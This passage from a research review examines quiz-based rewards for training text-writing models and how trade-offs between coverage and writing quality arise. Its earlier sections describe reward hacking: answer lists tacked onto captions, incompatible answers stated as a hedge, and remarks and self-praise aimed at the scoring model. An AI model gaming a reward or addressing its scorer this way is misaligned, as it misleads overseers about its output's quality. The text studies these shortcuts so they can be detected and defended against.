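Question writers are predictable, so a policy that has captioned thousands of images could learn to end its captions with a list of likely questions and their answers, such as "What colour is the kayak? Red. How many people are there? One. What is the person holding? A paddle." The list makes answers easier to find and leaves out facts that quizzes rarely cover. Suppose a caption contains the answers to 60% of the questions. If the reader finds 80% of those answers in prose and 98% in a list, the list raises the score from 0.48 to 0.59.

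The closest example from training is in the LinkedIn study. Some summaries ended with a ranked list of jobs the member might want, such as "Warehouse Manager" and "Assistant Manager", though the prompt hadn't asked for one. The lists were guesses at what the larger model had to predict, and the member's data didn't always support them. They always came in a new paragraph, so Arora and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any output with more than one paragraph. This penalty was enough in their tests, although a policy could in principle put the list in its only paragraph. The researchers also saw some promise in the lists as a feature for recommending jobs, if someone could verify them.

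*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a cruder version in a model that names emotions. Its reward compared the model's words with an answer key and ignored synonyms, so a longer list had more chances to match. The trained model produced long lists, and the researchers added a penalty based on the number of words in the list and in the key. A quiz is harder to exploit this way because a reader has to connect each answer to a question. When Fisch and colleagues rewarded captions just for containing an answer, more captions contained one, but their reader could recover fewer answers.

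### Stating several incompatible answers

A policy that is uncertain about a fact can state more than one version of it. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that a life jacket is orange and a 30% chance that it is red. A caption with only "orange" earns 0.40 on average if the reader never guesses. If the caption has "orange" in one sentence and "red" in another, and both colours are multiple-choice options, the reader may pick either, and the caption earns 0.35 on average. If only the correct colour is an option, the reader will probably choose it, and the caption earns 0.70.

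If q is the chance that the quiz lists the other colour among the wrong options, the caption with both colours earns

0.7(1 − q/2)

This is more than 0.40 whenever q is below 86%. Including the likely mistakes among the wrong options is therefore a partial defense. Telling the reader to decline when the text contradicts itself is another, if the reader follows the instruction.

True-or-false items are more vulnerable to reports that contradict themselves. If one section of a report says costs fell and another says they rose, the reader may mark either statement "true". ProxyReward's answer key consists mostly of true statements, so a report would seldom lose points for including the false claim as well.

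For quizzes, this follows from the formula, but Wen and colleagues saw a milder form in training. Their model learned to add clauses that named several things a user might be searching for. The reward rose when a rewritten query matched videos people had clicked and fell when it matched videos they had ignored. Extra keywords helped because clicked videos typically covered more topics. This hedging is milder because several search topics can all be reasonable, unlike two colours for one jacket. Relevance to the clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394 after the length penalties were introduced, so hedging evidently wasn't the best way to earn the reward.

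### Fitting the habits of one reader

A quiz score comes from one particular reader, which may put too much weight on the last sentence, on repeated words, or on instructions inside the text. A policy can learn to exploit these tendencies by trial and error. Signs of this would be odd phrases that recur across unrelated outputs, or remarks that seem to address the reader.

Such remarks appeared in the LinkedIn study when Arora and colleagues based the reward on the larger model's probabilities:

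R = (2y − 1)(log p(yes) − log p(no))

Here y is 1 if the member applied for the job and 0 otherwise. One summary from this run contained the claim that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high". It also focused on the member's recent applications and neglected other sources. A judge rated this run's summaries 75% for conciseness and 84.7% for accuracy. Training on right-or-wrong predictions produced summaries rated 94% and 89.5%, and a third reward, for ranking several jobs correctly, produced summaries rated 96% and 89%.

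A log-odds reward continues to favor emphatic claims after the predictor gives the correct answer, because they can make it more confident. Raising its confidence from 60% to 99% increases the reward from 0.41 to 4.6. The same change would add only 0.39 if the reward were the plain probability, and nothing if the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that models trained on a conventional reward model's scores added explanations and praise of their own writing, another kind of text aimed at the scorer. These additions averaged 417 of 1,872 units of length. With the paper's alternative reward, which compares responses, the average fell to 58 of 1,292. Praise alone doesn't raise a quiz score because it contains no answers, but an instruction on how to answer might. In the line-chart experiment, the gains carried over to several other readers, so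 at most a small part of them came from fitting one reader.

### Which defenses catch which shortcuts

New questions from a different question writer can reveal that a policy has learned to list answers to familiar questions, but they won't reveal padding or copying, because a text that includes more of the source also scores better on new questions. CapRL's long captions, for example, kept their lead on questions that weren't used in training. A trainer should also compare scores at similar lengths.

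A policy can also raise its score by writing text that happens to suit the model answering the quiz, and a second reader can help detect this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check. An AI agent wrote tests and revised them to make two models fail, its own model and a weaker one. The agent might have found quirks of those two models instead of making the tests harder in general, so the researchers also tested models whose results the agent never saw. On one test, the two models scored 43.5 and 51.2, and an outside model scored 39.1, so the difficulty carried over. For a quiz, the second reader's results should likewise not be used in training decisions. If a trainer uses them to choose the best version of the policy, that choice can favour text that happens to suit the second reader.

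Copying checks take little compute and catch long exact matches, but they miss paraphrase and can penalise necessary quotations. A model could also learn to evade the checks, though Pham and colleagues didn't find this. The share of authored sentences just below their copying threshold fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after.

Tracking measures outside the reward can reveal a problem early. At TikTok, automatic checks on length and on rewrites that hit the limit flagged a problem while the reward was still improving, and closer inspection found the cause. Over the next five months, the system rejected 4 of 20 weekly updates, 3 of them because of measures outside the reward.

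People still have to read outputs to find shortcuts that nobody has thought to measure. If 5% of outputs use one, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 92% chance of encountering it. A shortcut that raises the score should turn up sooner among the highest-scoring outputs. A padded report may look thorough on its own, so the reviewer should see it beside a shorter one with the same score.

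## Covering the facts versus writing well

A text can answer every quiz question, contain no errors and keep to its length limit, and still be badly written. It may give minor points as much space as major ones, put them in an unhelpful order, or never explain why they matter. A quiz mostly misses these faults because it measures how many facts a reader can find.

### Two introductions to one paper

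Take an invented paper about text reminders for hospital appointments. One possible introduction is focused:

> Missed appointments waste hospital time that other patients need. Text reminders help, but earlier trials sent them one day ahead, when a hospital can rarely refill a cancelled slot. We tested whether a reminder a week ahead works as well. It prevented as many missed appointments, and patients who cancelled did so early enough for the hospital to refill the slot.

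Another is a miniature of the whole paper:

> Earlier trials sent patients text reminders one day before their appointments. We randomised 8,412 patients at six clinics to reminders one or seven days ahead. Patients missed about the same share of appointments in both groups (9.1% with one-day reminders and 9.2% with seven-day reminders), but hospitals refilled 61% of cancelled slots with seven-day reminders, compared with 22% with one-day reminders. Patients under 30 missed more appointments than older patients.

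Suppose the quiz has four questions: When did previous trials send their reminders? How far ahead did the new trial send its earlier reminder? Did that reminder lead to more missed appointments? Which reminder let hospitals refill more slots? A reader could answer all four from either introduction, so both score 1.0.

The focused introduction makes an argument, in which the reader learns why late cancellations are a problem before learning about the earlier reminder, and the main result comes last. In the miniature, the main result is between two lesser statistics, and the reader never learns why anyone would want to send reminders earlier. The regression might interest a statistician, but a hospital manager would have to skip it.

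*HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating summaries, has people rate separately whether a summary contains all the important information and whether it contains only important information. A quiz measures the first but not the second. Measuring density, which *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) defines as the amount of substantive content relative to length, wouldn't help much either. The paper lists density separately from relevance, coherence and tone, and the miniature is probably the denser of the two, since it fits more facts into about 60 words.

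More questions would favour the miniature. If the quiz also covered the number of patients, the number of clinics, the statistical method and the age group that missed more appointments, the miniature would score 8 out of 8 and the focused introduction would score 4.

### Models writing sections of real papers

In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta reported that AI graders often prefer a model's version of a paper section to the expert's. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written papers, and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of about the same length. An AI grader then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders, and preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and graded.

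Grading with rubrics made the result more extreme, and the models won every time. The prompt for the initial rubrics asked for the specific claims, methods and results that a section of this particular paper "must convey", so the rubrics became long content checklists. Li and colleagues use the term "mini-paper" for a section that restates material from across the paper. Such a section met more of the criteria than the original, because the human authors had left that material for other sections.

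They then revised the rubric-writing instructions to favour the experts. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote the competing sections, produced the rubrics and graded both versions. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, received the scores and the grader's reasons, starting with the cases where the expert had done worst. It rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The process ran for seven rounds.

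On papers that Kimi-K2.6 hadn't seen, the gap between human and model scores went from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76 in the fifth round. Most of the change came from marking the model down. Its average fell from 7.6 to 2.7 out of 10, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. (Those final averages differ by only 2.3, so they may come from a different round.)

The fifth-round instructions give 35% to 40% of the weight to keeping within the section's role. An introduction should identify a gap in earlier work and sketch the contribution. If it includes an exact result or details of the model's architecture, it scores at most 5 out of 10 on that criterion. These rules would favour the focused introduction above, but they are severe, since many good introductions state their main numerical result.

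Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on rubrics of this kind. In a small blind comparison on their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. They found that the untrained model often wrote mini-papers with unnecessary numbers.

The study is small. Kimi-K2.6 revised the instructions using eight papers, and only five more were available for checking them. Muse Spark 1.1 had chosen all 13 as the best written of 400, so who counted as an expert depended partly on one model's judgment. The revisions were also meant to increase the gap, so its growth shows that the new criteria carried over to five other papers, but not that they measure good writing. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in papers rated as well written and by only 0.37 in poorly written ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

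The trained model also improved on one set of rubrics at the expense of another. After one round of training, its score on the rubrics it was trained on rose from 8.1 to 11.0, on a scale where the human original scores 10. Its score on the next set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets reversed the drop, but eight of the ten models tested still outscored the human sections on the second set. The 16 to 2 result didn't involve any human-written sections, and the raters were the researchers who had designed the reward.

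None of this work tested a quiz, since no reader had to answer questions using the sections. But checklists and quizzes both reward including a fact and never reward leaving one out, so a quiz drawn from a whole paper would probably favour mini-papers too. It is unknown how strongly a quiz would push a policy towards writing them, because Li and colleagues compared their trained model with the untrained one, not with a model trained on the original checklists.

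Graders don't always prefer the model's text, either. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time, and AI judges did so 70% to 95% of the time. These judges also rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, which may have made them less easily swayed by polished writing.

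The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources and followed the source's order less closely, yet raters found them more informative. A short text can therefore be more informative than a longer one if it includes the right facts.

### When facts are the purpose

The miniature introduction would make better reference notes than the focused one. Someone who wants to know the number of clinics doesn't need a well-built argument. Some texts in this field may be meant mostly to convey facts, and for those a quiz is a fairly direct test of quality.

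Some generated text doesn't need to be enjoyable for people to read. CapRL's captions, for example, were used as training data and improved the vision-language models trained on them. In the context-compression system that Cui and colleagues built, only a model reads the summary. *EffComp* (2026) describes a compressor that doesn't write at all and only selects which sentences of a document to keep. Its reward combines correct answers with brevity. Training favours heavier compression if any of the shortened versions leads to a correct answer, and lighter compression otherwise.

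Choosing facts is easier in these compression systems because the question is known in advance, so a fact is relevant if it helps to answer it. Someone writing an introduction has to guess what readers will want. Captions fall somewhere in between. Style matters a little even in captions, because a model trained on millions of them may pick up their habits, such as listing every object in a scene.

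### Choosing questions that reward selection

Whoever writes the quiz makes an editorial choice about which facts matter, because the policy earns marks only for facts the questions cover. The four-question quiz about hospital reminders rewards the argument but not the sample size, while the eight-question version rewards both equally.

A model may make that choice differently from an expert. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 13 models summarised the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. If a 10-word summary still answered a question, the question presumably covered information the model prioritised. Eighteen experts rated the same questions from 1 to 5. The correlation between the models' choices and the experts' ratings was 0.35 at best.

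All three physicians gave a 5 for importance to the question about significant statistical results in medical trials, and one called it the main thing physicians look for. The models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5 on the same scale.

These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the test covered summaries, not quiz writing. The experts also disagreed with one another. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics, where no question set would satisfy everyone. GPT-4o's direct ratings of the questions had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.25 for its summaries. A trainer who can't hire experts might ask a model to rate the draft questions before using them.

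Experts can also influence a quiz without writing it. If the question writer works from an expert's introduction rather than the whole paper, the questions will mostly cover what the expert chose to include. The early quizzes based on human summaries worked this way.

Questions can also be weighted by importance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts rubric criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) separates required points from optional ones. Suppose the four central questions about hospital reminders count 1 each and the four detail questions count 0.25 each. The focused introduction's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, but the miniature still scores 1.0 because weights alone don't penalize including a detail.

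The trainer could make the focused introduction score higher than the miniature by treating the details as pitfalls and subtracting 0.25 for each one the reader finds. The focused introduction would then score 4/4 and the miniature 3/4. Li and colleagues' revised rubrics do something similar, and both methods can penalize a detail that a good writer had a reason to include.

A quiz can test some kinds of emphasis by limiting what the reader sees. In the earlier example of a patient with chest pain, a reader given only the first two sentences of each answer would find the advice to call an ambulance in just one of them.

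### Adding a score for the writing

A quiz can also be one part of a reward, while a rubric or judge scores style and structure. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) combines scores for writing quality, length and format, after putting them on a common scale so that length and format can't overwhelm quality. A quiz score could be added to such a mixture, along with a correctness reward for claims that no question tests.

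The result depends on how the trainer combines the scores. Let Q be the quiz score and W the writing score, both from 0 to 1. Three possible rules are:

- Weighted sum: R = 0.5Q + 0.5W
- Minimum score: R = 0.5Q + 0.5W if Q ≥ 0.7, and 0.5Q otherwise
- Pass mark: R = W if Q ≥ 0.7, and 0 otherwise

The table applies them to four invented introductions:

| Introduction | Q | W | Weighted sum | Minimum score | Pass mark |
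|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Miniature | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Elegant but vague | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With the weighted sum, the vague introduction ranks above the plain one despite answering only half of the questions. The minimum score prevents this, but the miniature still ranks above the plain introduction because coverage above 0.7 continues to raise the score. With the pass mark, extra coverage adds nothing to the score, and the miniature drops to third.

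Changing the weights can solve one problem and cause another. If the quiz counts for 80% of the sum, the vague introduction comes last, but the miniature comes first, scoring 0.90 to the focused one's 0.82. A quiz weight of 60% avoids both problems in this example, though a trainer would have to find that value by trial and error.

With any threshold, some texts will also pass or fail by luck. With ten independent questions, a text that supports 80% of the answers scores below 0.7 about 12% of the time, and a text that supports half of them scores 0.7 or higher about 17% of the time.

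Experiments in mathematics favour requiring a minimum on the harder goal before rewarding the easier one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, rewarded a 7B model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because brevity was much easier to achieve than correctness. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their variant of GRPO, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Fluent prose may likewise be easier for a model than full coverage, but the experiments didn't include writing.

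*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a small weight isn't always safe. Training can favor a small reward that the policy gets every time over a large one that it gets only occasionally. If attempts at the main goal succeed 30% of the time, the main reward has to be more than 3.3 times as large as the small one to be worth more on average. The paper calculates a ratio of about 3.9 for GRPO.

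*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) did include writing. The main reward was a rubric score, and a response had to score at least 0.5 to get full credit for length and for a separate reward model's score. Dropping these extra rewards and using the rubric score alone lowered results on writing tests by more than four points for all three models.

Their results also show that, even among responses that met the minimum, the extra scores often favoured the one with the lower rubric score. CONCUR adjusts the extra scores so that they never favour a response with a lower main score, which raised writing results on all three models.

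That adjustment would work badly for a quiz. If the quiz were the main reward, the extra scores could no longer raise the focused introduction above the miniature, however much better it read. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is wrong when a designer wants an extra score to outweigh a small difference in the main one. Making the quiz pass or fail wouldn't help, because CONCUR then ignores differences in the extra scores among responses that pass.

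Multiplying the scores is another way to stop a high one from making up for a low one. When training a model to continue stories, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric score by a measure of how closely the text matched the human original in 12 respects, including sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation. With the rubric alone, the trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human stories. With the multiplier, the average fell to 20 and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.
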